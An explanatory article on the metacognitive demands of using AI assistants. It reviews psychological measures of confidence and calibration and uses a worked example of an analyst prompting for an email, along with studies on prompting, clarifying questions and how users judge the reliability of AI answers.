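# The metacognitive demands of working with AI assistants: planning, monitoring and controlling the interaction

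## What metacognition is and how it applies to using an AI assistant

Metacognition means assessing and steering one's own thinking. A student who notices that they haven't understood a page and rereads it is doing both. Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed requests with newly written text or code. Working with them requires a lot of metacognition because they do much of the writing and calculating, while the person has to work out what to ask for and whether the result is any good. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this observation to give a general account of why people find such systems hard to use. That account draws on fifty years of psychology, as do the measures in most of the experiments that followed.

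### Monitoring and control

John Flavell, an American developmental psychologist who studied how children become aware of their own thinking, introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s. It grew out of "metamemory", a term Flavell had used in 1971 (Georghiades, 2004). Flavell defined metacognition broadly, as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena. In Flavell's examples, people engage in metacognition when they notice that they are having more trouble with one thing than another, or when it occurs to them to check a claim before believing it.

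Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, proposed a framework for metacognition that psychologists still use. It divides thinking into two levels. The object-level consists of ordinary thinking, such as reading, remembering and deciding, and the meta-level holds a model of what the object-level is doing. Monitoring sends information up to update that model, while control sends information down to start, continue or end an activity. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking brings back no information by itself, so a person who controls an activity without monitoring it doesn't know how it is going.

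When someone reads an assistant's summary of a contract, following the clauses is object-level work. Sensing that they haven't really understood clause four is monitoring, and opening the original contract to check is control.

People act on their monitoring whether or not it is accurate. Nelson and Narens describe a 1988 experiment in which Nelson and Leonesio told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. On the test afterwards, the students recalled 49% of the items. In the model, learners stop studying when their judgement of how well they know an item reaches the level they were aiming for, so they stop too early if that judgement is too high. One suspected cause was that people judged their learning while the item was still fresh in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to recalling it later. Motivation may have played a part too, and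 Nelson and Narens wanted more work on that. Somebody who stops checking an AI answer once it feels right is also relying on their own judgement to decide when to stop, and can stop too early in the same way.

Tankelevitch and colleagues, following earlier psychologists, distinguish two sources that monitoring can draw on, metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge is what a person consciously believes about their own thinking, such as "I tend to miss errors in spreadsheets". Metacognitive experiences are what they feel during the task, such as familiarity, difficulty, a suspicion of having misread something, or the ease of taking in the text (processing fluency). Each can influence the other. Someone who repeatedly struggles with statistics may come to believe they are bad at it, and that belief comes back to mind the next time a table looks confusing.

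The two can also conflict. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026), which deals with long-term AI use, gives an example. A person may know that a decision with real consequences deserves at least one independent check, but during a pleasant conversation with an assistant, they also feel confident that the matter is settled. If they act on that feeling, they skip the check and build the next part of the conversation on a conclusion that nobody verified.

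### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. For example, two people might each answer ten questions and get seven right. Person A says "70% sure" every time. Person B says "95% sure" on the seven right answers and "85% sure" on the three wrong ones.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 70% | 85% |
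| Average confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Actual success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence minus success rate | 0 points | +22 points |

Person A has perfect calibration, meaning that average confidence matches the success rate. But A has no resolution, because the ratings don't distinguish the three wrong answers from the right ones. Person B has perfect resolution, since every right answer got a higher confidence rating than every wrong one. B's calibration is bad, because B's average confidence is 22 points too high.

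Poor calibration matters more when someone is deciding whether they can do a job without help, because they need a fair idea of their overall success rate. Poor resolution matters more when they have ten answers and time to recheck only three, because they need to pick out the ones most likely to be wrong. B would do very well at this second task despite being wildly overconfident.

A single score can hide all this. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Person A scores 0.210 and Person B 0.2185, which makes them look like nearly the same kind of judge. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard way to take the score apart:

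Brier score = O + C − R

O is the variance in the outcomes, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both people. C is the calibration penalty, calculated at each confidence level and then averaged, and R is the credit for resolution. C and R are both 0 for A. For B, C = 0.2185 and R = 0.21, so a large penalty and a large credit almost cancel.

Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently, which can confuse readers. Fleming and Lau use "bias" for over- or underconfidence and "sensitivity" for resolution, and they list "metacognitive accuracy" as another name for sensitivity. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people solve law-school reasoning problems with ChatGPT. They use "metacognitive accuracy" for how close a person's estimate of their own score is to the real one, which is much nearer to calibration.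 So when a paper reports that AI use lowered metacognitive accuracy, it helps to check which quantity the researchers computed.

### The measures

The simplest measure is signed estimation error, the number of questions people think they got right minus the number they actually got right. If a person guesses 17 out of 20 and scored 13, the error is +4, an overestimate. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on learning with AI assistants, uses the opposite sign convention, subtracting the guess from the score. The average of 0.93 in its no-AI group therefore means that people underestimated their score on a six-question test by about one question.

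One rating per person is easy to collect, but Fleming and Lau point out that it can't distinguish a general tendency to estimate high or low from a real inability to notice one's own mistakes. Group averages can also hide errors. If half the group guesses three too high and the other half three too low, the mean error is zero even though everybody was wrong. For this reason, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias, the systematic part of the error, from noise, the part that scatters in both directions.

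Resolution needs a confidence rating for every answer. In the 2024 ChatGPT experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked after each of 20 problems how confident the person was that their response was correct, with a 100-step slider running from "unsure" to "certain". From ratings like these researchers compute the area under the curve, or AUC. Pair every right answer with every wrong one. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Person B has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs and the right answer wins all of them, for an AUC of 1. Person A ties all 21 and gets 0.5, which is chance. Had B also given 95% to one of the three wrong answers, seven pairs would have been ties and the AUC would have dropped to 17.5 / 21, or about 0.83. (The curve in the name plots the share of right answers above a confidence cutoff against the share of wrong answers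 above it, for every possible cutoff.)

The AUC usefully ignores how high a person's confidence runs overall, but it has two weaknesses for AI experiments. First, it can't be calculated for a person who got everything right or everything wrong. On the short test in *Designing Against Deskilling*, this excluded 64 of the 146 people in the no-AI group, and the exclusions weren't random because they removed only perfect scores and zeros. Second, Fleming and Lau explain that the same person tends to show a higher AUC on an easier task. An assistant changes how many answers people get right, so a difference in AUC between people with and without one may partly reflect a difference in scores.

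Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is meant to address the second weakness. It builds on d′, a standard measure of how well a person tells the possible answers apart, regardless of any bias towards one of them. Meta-d′ is the d′ that someone with ideal insight into their own decisions would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence. Fleming and Lau consider meta-d′ the best available measure of sensitivity, but their treatment assumes questions of roughly constant difficulty, and everyday requests to an assistant vary widely in difficulty.

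Questionnaires can also measure metacognition. Fernandes and colleagues mention one, the Collaborative AI Metacognition Scale (Sidra and Mason, 2026), which covers how actively people plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking while they work with AI. A person can score high on such a scale and still misjudge their answers, so it complements the other measures but can't replace them.

Estimation error, AUC and meta-d′ all require a known right answer. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask how anyone could objectively score the quality of an AI-written email, and there is no good way to do so yet. This partly explains why so much of the evidence comes from exam questions.

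### The framework of metacognitive demands

Tankelevitch and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, compare the user of generative AI to a manager who delegates to a team. The manager first has to decide what to delegate, then understand the goal, break it into jobs that other people can carry out, assess what comes back and change the plan when needed. A person who does the whole job alone can leave most of this unspoken. When they write an email to a senior colleague, for example, they just adopt the right tone. To get the same email from an assistant, they may have to notice that the tone matters and describe it.

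The comparison describes the user's job and shouldn't be read as advice to treat the system like an employee. In one of the user studies behind the framework, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that non-experts brought expectations from human conversation to their prompts and kept using socially appropriate wording instead of wording that worked.

In this framework, metacognitive demand is how much monitoring and control a task requires. Tankelevitch and colleagues name self-awareness and well-adjusted confidence (good calibration and good resolution together) as the monitoring abilities that matter most here. The control abilities they name are flexibility in changing one's approach and task decomposition, or breaking a task into steps. They concede that task decomposition is only partly metacognitive, since it also requires thinking about the task itself.

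The user first has to write a prompt, which requires being aware of their goal and often dividing it into parts. If the output disappoints, they have to work out whether the prompt was unclear, a setting was wrong, the system is weak at this kind of task, or the result was bad by chance. Two properties of generative AI make this harder. One is "model flexibility", as the framework terms it. The system accepts requests at almost any level of abstraction and lets the user adjust many things, so there is nothing to indicate how specific to be. The other is that output varies even when the prompt stays the same, so one bad answer is weak evidence that the prompt was bad.

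The system's originality matters when the user evaluates its answer. It produces new content, often at length, whereas a search engine retrieves existing pages. People who used to write now spend their time judging text or code that they didn't write. To do that well, they need an accurate sense of their own ability to judge it, and it may contain kinds of errors that no human colleague would make.

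Choosing what to automate is the third place, and Tankelevitch and colleagues trace it to generality. Older automation mostly did one job in one setting, with designers who had worked out the division of labour and operators trained for it. A general-purpose assistant might help with nearly anything, so the question of whether to use it comes up all day long, and it falls to users who may have no training in either the system or the task. They have to compare how well they would do alone with how well they would do with help, and be ready to change habits that aren't paying off. (Handing mental work to an outside aid is what psychologists call cognitive offloading.)

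Metacognitive demand is only one of many sources of cognitive load, the total mental effort that a task takes. Tankelevitch and colleagues give the example of having to type a prompt instead of speaking it, which adds effort but hardly any extra monitoring or control. Working out what the prompt should achieve adds both effort and metacognitive demand. The distinction matters for designers because a question such as "what is this summary for?" may improve a user's monitoring but also tire them out. It also matters for measurement. A general workload questionnaire can't show whether people found a task hard because they had a lot to read or because they didn't know when to stop.

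Tankelevitch and colleagues argued for the framework using earlier psychology and existing user studies. They ran no experiment of their own, and they acknowledge gaps in their evidence. Their evidence that self-confidence governs reliance on AI came from systems that give a recommendation or a classification, such as advice on chess moves. They found no comparable work on generative AI that measured and manipulated users' self-confidence. Their evidence on everyday workflows came mostly from short studies of programmers using tools that newer ones have long since replaced. Later in 2024, Fernandes and colleagues still described the demands as theoretical and the empirical research on monitoring as scarce.

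Many of the troubles in those user studies have a second explanation. People who can't tell why a prompt failed may be monitoring poorly, or the system may be giving them no feedback to monitor. Tankelevitch and colleagues accept that missing feedback is part of the problem, but they still see a metacognitive failure in participants who avoided effective prompt designs even after the interviewer had demonstrated them. That is suggestive, though those participants may not have believed the interviewer. A better test would measure people's metacognitive abilities beforehand and see whether those abilities predict success with an assistant among people who know the subject equally well. The framework's list of open questions includes studies of roughly this kind.

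Even without that test, the framework has been useful as a guide for research in other settings. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), for example, uses it to study people who ask chatbots health questions.

### Does judging the system count?

When an assistant answers a tax question, the user can ask whether the assistant is good at tax and whether they would notice if it were wrong. Tankelevitch and colleagues count only the second question as metacognition, because it is about the user's own thinking. The first is closer to what other researchers call trust, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as an attitude towards the system, namely an expectation that it will help its users in an uncertain situation.

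The opposing view is that metacognition can no longer be limited to a person's own thinking. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between learners and generative AI, describes metacognition in these settings as "distributed across the human-AI system" and includes judging how the AI might fail.

Self-confidence and confidence in the AI should be kept apart because they can predict different things. In the chess study that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, people's confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, and their confidence in the AI did not. But the difficulty of measuring the two separately supports the opposing view. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how confident they were in responses they had reached with ChatGPT's help. A rating of 90 might mean "I followed the argument and it holds", or it might mean "ChatGPT is usually right". Much of what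 experiments report as self-confidence probably includes some trust in the assistant, and calculating AUC or meta-d′ afterwards will not separate them.

### Does the skill carry over between domains?

People can use the same assistant for code, medicine and cover letters, so it matters whether someone who judges their own knowledge well in one of these areas also does so in the others. Psychologists haven't settled this. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (2025), a preregistered study (its hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance), tested visual perception, memory for events and general knowledge. It found substantial correlations across the three in both metacognitive bias and efficiency, even after controlling for cognitive ability. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, which covers ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland with between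 253 and 547 adults, supports a more cautious conclusion. A weak general ability, with one cluster for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones, best described its data.

Some of the older disagreement may come from how studies measured metacognition. As *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* explains, the AUC varies with task performance, so people who are good at two tasks can appear to have good metacognition on both.

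Most work with an assistant falls on the cognitive side of that divide, which gives some reason to expect carry-over from one subject to another. But the laboratory tasks asked people to judge their own answers. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that recognising the odd ways generative AI fails takes expertise separate from knowledge of the subject. An accountant, for example, may know which of their own sums to recheck but not which of the assistant's.

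## Turning a goal into a prompt and revising it

Most requests to an assistant start from a goal that the person has only partly put into words. Take Maya, an analyst who has to tell her director that a market report due on Friday will be two weeks late because a supplier sent its data late. She types "Write an email to my director about the report delay" and gets four polite paragraphs of apology. The English is fine and she could send it, but the email doesn't ask the director for anything. Reading it, Maya realises that she needs the director to decide whether to wait for the full report or publish a shorter one on Friday without the supplier's figures.

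### From goal to instruction

Maya had thought of the email as a piece of news and hadn't noticed that its purpose was to get an answer by Wednesday. The bad draft helped, because noticing that something is missing from a text is often easier than listing beforehand everything it should contain.

She also has requirements that she wouldn't normally state, and the assistant won't have them unless she writes them down. The director reads email on a phone, has never heard of the supplier and dislikes long apologies. The colleague who manages the supplier will get a copy, so the email mustn't blame anyone.

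The next step is task decomposition. The parts here could be settling the facts, deciding what to ask the director, drafting, cutting the draft to length and adjusting the tone. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that the parts can go into a single prompt as separate instructions or into several prompts in sequence, and that the user sometimes has to reassemble the pieces by hand. They cite programmers who worked well with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, after dividing their work into small, well-defined jobs. One developer they quote wrote instructions as if for "a stupid collaborator". Each extra step gives Maya another output to read, but splitting the task also lets her see which step went wrong.

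In her second prompt, she asks for an email of under 100 words that gives the new date and the reason in the first sentence. The email should then ask the director to choose by Wednesday between waiting and publishing a shorter version. It should contain at most one apology and no blame.

### Why instructions are harder than text to continue

Maya could have skipped most of that by typing "Dear Helen, the market report will be two weeks late because" and letting a language model continue. Her opening would have set the tone and level of formality, so she wouldn't have had to describe them.

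Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023), in *Choice Over Control*, call a prompt diegetic when it is part of the text the person is writing. (In the study of film and fiction, "diegetic" describes whatever belongs inside the story.) A non-diegetic prompt is an instruction about the text, such as "keep it short and don't grovel" for an email, and it won't appear in the finished version. The model receives both kinds as input, but writing them is a different task for the person.

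To compare five text editors, Dang and colleagues had 129 people write five short texts each, spending about five minutes per text. Four of the editors offered continuations from a version of GPT-3, an early language model. These editors showed either one suggestion or three, with or without a box for typing instructions. People used the box for only about one request in five, and their instructions averaged two and a half words. They rated editors with the box as giving them more influence over the text, but also as more distracting. With a single suggestion, the box raised the acceptance rate from 45% to 65%. With three suggestions, the rate averaged 74%.

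One reason they give is that the writer has to switch from thinking about the story to thinking about what to tell the system. Another is that recognising a good sentence is easier than describing it in advance. One participant found it "just as difficult to think of the instruction" as to write the text. Opinion was split, though, with 24 people saying they preferred the editors without instructions and 21 preferring those with them.

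These people were using the feature for the first time, in a small pop-up box in the middle of a sentence, and many users have since had years of practice at writing instructions. Dang and colleagues still expect switching to take effort however good the models get, and a better model probably couldn't remove that effort entirely. Maya can avoid some of it by pasting in an old email that the director liked and asking for one in the same style.

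Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that the effort of being explicit could also train people who persevere to know their own goals and break down their tasks, but they have not tested this.

### How much detail to give

Even when Maya knows exactly what she wants, she has to decide how specific to be. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, call this abstraction matching, which means choosing wording at a level of detail that the system will reliably turn into the result the user has in mind. Even a request for a two-minute timer can be worded in many ways, and Liu and colleagues note that few of them typically worked with the voice assistants of the time.

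Older systems often failed to understand a request made at the wrong level of abstraction, which was annoying but showed people where the limits were. A large language model will turn almost any wording into something plausible. Sarkar and others had earlier named the resulting problem "fuzzy abstraction matching". Because so many wordings work to some extent, users find it hard to learn which ones work well. Maya gets a fluent email whether she writes six words or dictates every sentence, so the fluency doesn't help her judge whether she said enough. The assistant has to guess whatever she leaves out, but if she spells out too much, she has more or less written the email herself.

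Liu and colleagues tried to help by showing people how the system had interpreted their request. Their spreadsheet tool used Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, to turn a request into code, and then translated the code back into a plain-English request that the user could edit and send again. In a study with 24 people, those who saw these translations had a better understanding of what the system could do and what kind of language it needed than those who got general guidance on phrasing. This approach suits spreadsheets because there is exact code to translate back, which isn't the case when an assistant writes an email.

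### Finding out why an output is poor

Suppose Maya's detailed prompt still produces an email that opens with two sentences of apology. The cause could be the prompt, a setting, the model's limits or chance, and each calls for a different response. Rewriting the prompt every time, which is the natural reaction, often wastes effort.

| Cause | How it might arise for Maya | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
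| Prompt | "No more than one apology" leaves room for a long one | Change that instruction only, then run the prompt several times | Rewrite the prompt |
| Settings | A saved preference for warm, detailed replies applies to every chat | Keep the prompt and switch the preference off | Change the setting |
| Model's limits | The model can't keep to the length and still cover every point | Give it the clearest prompt she can write for a smaller piece of the job | Do that piece herself or use another tool |
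| Chance | Most drafts are fine and she happened to get a bad one | Run the same prompt again in new chats | Keep the prompt and take another draft |

The easiest test is to run the prompt again. Suppose a sound prompt gives a bad email 30% of the time and a faulty one does so 70% of the time, and Maya initially thinks hers is equally likely to be either. After one bad email, the probability that her prompt is faulty is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%. If she runs it twice more and gets two more bad emails, the probability rises to 93%. If both new emails are good, it falls to 30%. She should use a new chat each time, because earlier drafts in the same conversation can influence later ones.

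Success can mislead her in the same way. If Maya adds "please" to a faulty prompt and it has no effect, the next email still has a 30% chance of being good, and she may conclude that politeness works. Three bad emails with the old wording followed by three good ones with the new would be much better evidence, because with these numbers that would happen less than 1% of the time if the change had no effect.

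She should also change one thing at a time. If she rewrites the apology instruction, switches off the saved preference and picks a different model all at once, she may get a good email without learning which change mattered. The method has weaknesses of its own. It can miss two changes that work only in combination, and Tankelevitch and colleagues note that adjusting one part of a prompt can unintentionally alter another part of the output. A limit of the model is the hardest cause to establish, because there is always some wording that she hasn't tried. (When to give up on an exchange is a separate decision.)

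Diagnosing a prompt this carefully is worthwhile when Maya will use it every week or can't easily repair the output herself. For a single email, it is quicker to delete the extra apology, which takes her five seconds.

### What untrained users do instead

The best-known study of untrained prompting is now mostly of historical interest. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people with no background in prompt design to improve a GPT-3 chatbot that talked users through a recipe. Some struggled to get started, and participants drew firm conclusions from very few trials. They expected the model to have human abilities it lacked, and in other cases underestimated it. As mentioned earlier, they also prompted it as if they were talking to a person.

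GPT-3 was sensitive to phrasing in ways that later models are not, so the particular prompts that failed in 2023 are weak evidence about current assistants. But users' habit of judging a prompt by one or two outputs will mislead them for as long as outputs vary from one run to the next.

Beginning programmers had similar trouble. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, studied 120 of them at three institutions and found that they struggled to write and edit prompts. The students might have lacked the technical vocabulary, or they might not have realised how much information the model needed. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested both explanations by altering the technical terms in students' prompts and tracing how students edited them. The information in a prompt predicted whether it succeeded,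 while weak vocabulary merely tended to accompany failure. Students also got stuck making trivial edits. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt that lacks a necessary fact has misdiagnosed the problem.

### The Oxford medical trial

Striking evidence that people leave out necessary facts comes from medicine. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten doctor-written ones. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a 2024 language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

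When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Part of the explanation is what people typed. Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the first message contained only some of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, reported severe stomach pain after a takeaway but left out where the pain was and how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

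Incomplete messages explain only part of the gap. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Missing details and the model's own mistakes in dialogue caused this drop of roughly 29 points. The rate fell by at least another 31 points because participants left relevant conditions the model had mentioned out of their answers. Better prompts could have prevented much of the first drop but little of the second.

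Some omissions also come from not knowing the subject, not just from a lack of self-awareness. Maya knows what her director is like and only has to notice that it matters. But somebody with stomach pain may not know that its location, which a doctor would ask about, helps to tell gallstones from indigestion, and reflecting on their own goals won't teach them that.

### Do newer assistants ask?

Users wouldn't have to think of every detail themselves if assistants asked for what was missing, as a doctor does, but for a long time assistants hardly ever asked. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which people had marked as ambiguous. The answer to "Who was the president?", for instance, depends on the year. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of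 the ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, however, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones.

That gap probably overstates how often the models detected ambiguity without asking about it. Many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their correct labels came from a tendency to give that answer. The main test told the models to answer the question directly, which gave them little encouragement to ask for clarification.

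Newer models ask more questions, but how often they ask varies widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, after they had already done a good deal of it based on guesses.

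*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested more recent models as agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Asking didn't reliably improve results. Across runs of the same task, five models did worse when they asked a question than when they didn't, and four did better. In one failure, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024.

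Simulated users may be a poor stand-in for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than the participants had. Real users may well leave out more information than simulated ones, so asking them a good question could recover more.

Maya can tell the assistant to ask her questions before it writes, and the wording of a request affects how agents behave. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review things first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead, though they were mostly seeking confirmation. But in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given a general instruction to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague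 to recover what was missing. They propose training models to learn both when and how to ask, with a separate reward for each.

### The work of checking what the assistant inferred

An assistant that doesn't ask has to fill the gaps itself. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that research a question and write a report, distinguishes agents that state an assumption and carry on from agents that show no sign of having noticed a gap. If the assistant writes "I've assumed that you want to keep the Friday deadline", Maya can correct it in seconds, but if it doesn't state the assumption, she has to find it in the finished email.

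Clarifying questions should avoid this problem, but they seem to create another one. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant that asked two questions before answering with one that answered straight away, in an experiment with 180 people. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation, with a list of firm requirements always on the screen. One of the three answers each person received met all the requirements, and the other two broke one each. The assistant's questions were about preferences, such as whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. A flawed answer would respect that preference but have the lock arrive in two weeks when it had to be installed within one.

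| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |

The questions saved people some work, since fewer of them had to ask again for something that suited them better. They also felt that the assistant had understood them. But they became more willing to accept answers without getting better at telling good ones from bad. Acceptance rose by 15 points for good answers and 13 points for bad ones.

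The effect was strongest for the parts of an answer that the assistant had asked about. When the flaw lay in one of those parts, people accepted 60% of flawed answers and correctly described the flaw in 23% of cases. When it lay elsewhere, they accepted 43% and correctly described the flaw in 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about something makes it feel settled. But those parts also followed the person's choices, so people may have looked at them less closely because they liked what they saw. The experiment can't separate these explanations. General trust in the assistant didn't differ measurably between the groups, although people who had answered questions reported less need to double-check.

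Clarifying questions can still be useful. Zheng and colleagues fixed the share of flawed answers at two in three for both groups, but in ordinary use a good question should improve the answer. At these acceptance rates, people would accept fewer flawed answers overall if the questions reduced the number of flawed answers by more than a quarter (39 / 52 = 0.75). For the gallstones patient, a question about where the pain was could easily achieve that reduction. A question about Maya's preferred tone wouldn't stop the assistant from getting the new date wrong, and answering it might make her read the email less carefully. She also wouldn't have a list of requirements beside the draft, as the participants did, unless she had written one for the prompt.

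## Judging whether an AI answer is reliable

Maya would notice a wrong date in the email because she knows the right one, but she often has to judge answers without already knowing what is correct. Suppose she asks the assistant whether the supplier owes her company compensation for the late data. She gets three tidy paragraphs saying that it does, provided she gives notice within 30 days. Maya has never studied contract law, but she can compare the answer with what she already knows or believes, check it against the contract, or consider how sure the assistant sounds. The speed, length and polish of the answer may also sway her without her noticing.

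### Knowledge and prior views

Maya's own knowledge protects her only if she knows what the assistant got wrong, and on difficult subjects most people don't. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 200 US adults hard multiple-choice exam questions and answers from language models of the time. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The researchers also found no reliable evidence that people who thought they knew a topic well were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

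People also treat agreement with their own view as a sign that an answer is right. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and Yin that used an older kind of AI, which classifies things rather than writing text. Participants who had no information about the AI's accuracy judged the AI by how often it agreed with them, but only if they were confident in their own judgement.

Trusting an AI answer more when it matches your own is sensible if you are usually right. Say Maya gets 70% of yes-or-no contract questions right, the assistant gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, the assistant is right 90% of the time (0.56 / 0.62), and when they disagree, it is right 63% of the time. If Maya is only guessing, the assistant is still right 80% of the time when they agree. If a common misconception leads her to get just 40% of such questions right, that figure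 falls to 73%, so agreement should make her more suspicious of the answer.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when Maya and the assistant tend to make the same mistakes. If her prompt was "They owe us compensation, don't they?", the assistant may just be repeating her view.

### External checks

Checking the answer against the contract gives Maya better evidence than any of this, but a check only helps if it could reveal the particular error. Confirming that the contract mentions late delivery, for example, wouldn't show her that the answer gives the wrong notice period.

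*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people reviewing a coding agent's work, which contained a planted defect. In 40 cases, they investigated a risk related to the task's requirements. Five of those checks couldn't have exposed the defect because they concerned plausible risks that were unrelated to it. In another five, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant. They recognised the defect in the remaining 30 cases and fixed it in 26. One defect involved refunds, and testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it because the balance should have been zero.

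Asking a second assistant is quick, but it is a less independent check than it looks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared which questions two models and groups of three people got right. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60, against 0.41 between people and a model. The people were slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall, yet they corrected more of its errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. If Maya asks another assistant about the notice period and it also answers 30 days, she should be somewhat reassured, but a colleague who has handled such a claim could tell her more. (Whether a check is worth its cost is a separate decision.)

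### Processing fluency

People are more likely to believe something when it feels easy to take in, a feeling psychologists call processing fluency. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews experiments in which statements seemed truer when they were easier to perceive. For example, people are more inclined to believe a statement if it is printed in a colour that stands out from the background or if they have encountered it before.

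Decorative photos can have a similar effect. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) describes people rapidly judging claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". They judged that claim true more often when it came with a photo of a bowl of macadamia nuts, although the photo is no evidence about the plant's relatives.

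Relying on fluency may be reasonable in general. One explanation is that true information is easier to process on average, and people learn this from experience. In *Truth feels easy*, Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021) found that information feels easier to process when people know it is true, which supports part of this explanation. There is also evidence that people can learn the opposite. In a 2007 experiment, Christian Unkelbach taught participants to associate easily read statements with falsehood, and they then applied this association to statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before.

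If people have learned to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, AI writing may make that sign less reliable. Someone who explains contract law clearly usually understands some of it, but a language model can write just as clearly about a rule that doesn't exist. When every answer reads well, good prose can raise Maya's confidence in all of them without helping her find the wrong ones. This is an inference from experiments that used short statements and no AI output.

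Speed can have the same effect. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged answers to problems as more correct if the answers appeared sooner. They suggest that by producing a lot of text quickly, an assistant could mislead users into trusting both the text and their own ability to evaluate it. More confident people also tend to think for less time and change their minds less often, so they might check less. In 2024, all of this was a hypothesis about generative AI, and Tankelevitch and colleagues called for tests of it.

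### Speed with real AI answers

Later experiments with AI output mostly don't support the idea that faster answers seem more correct. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer, after which the text appeared at the same rate for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Participants often thought a delay meant the AI was deliberating, although some found the long waits frustrating or began to doubt the system.

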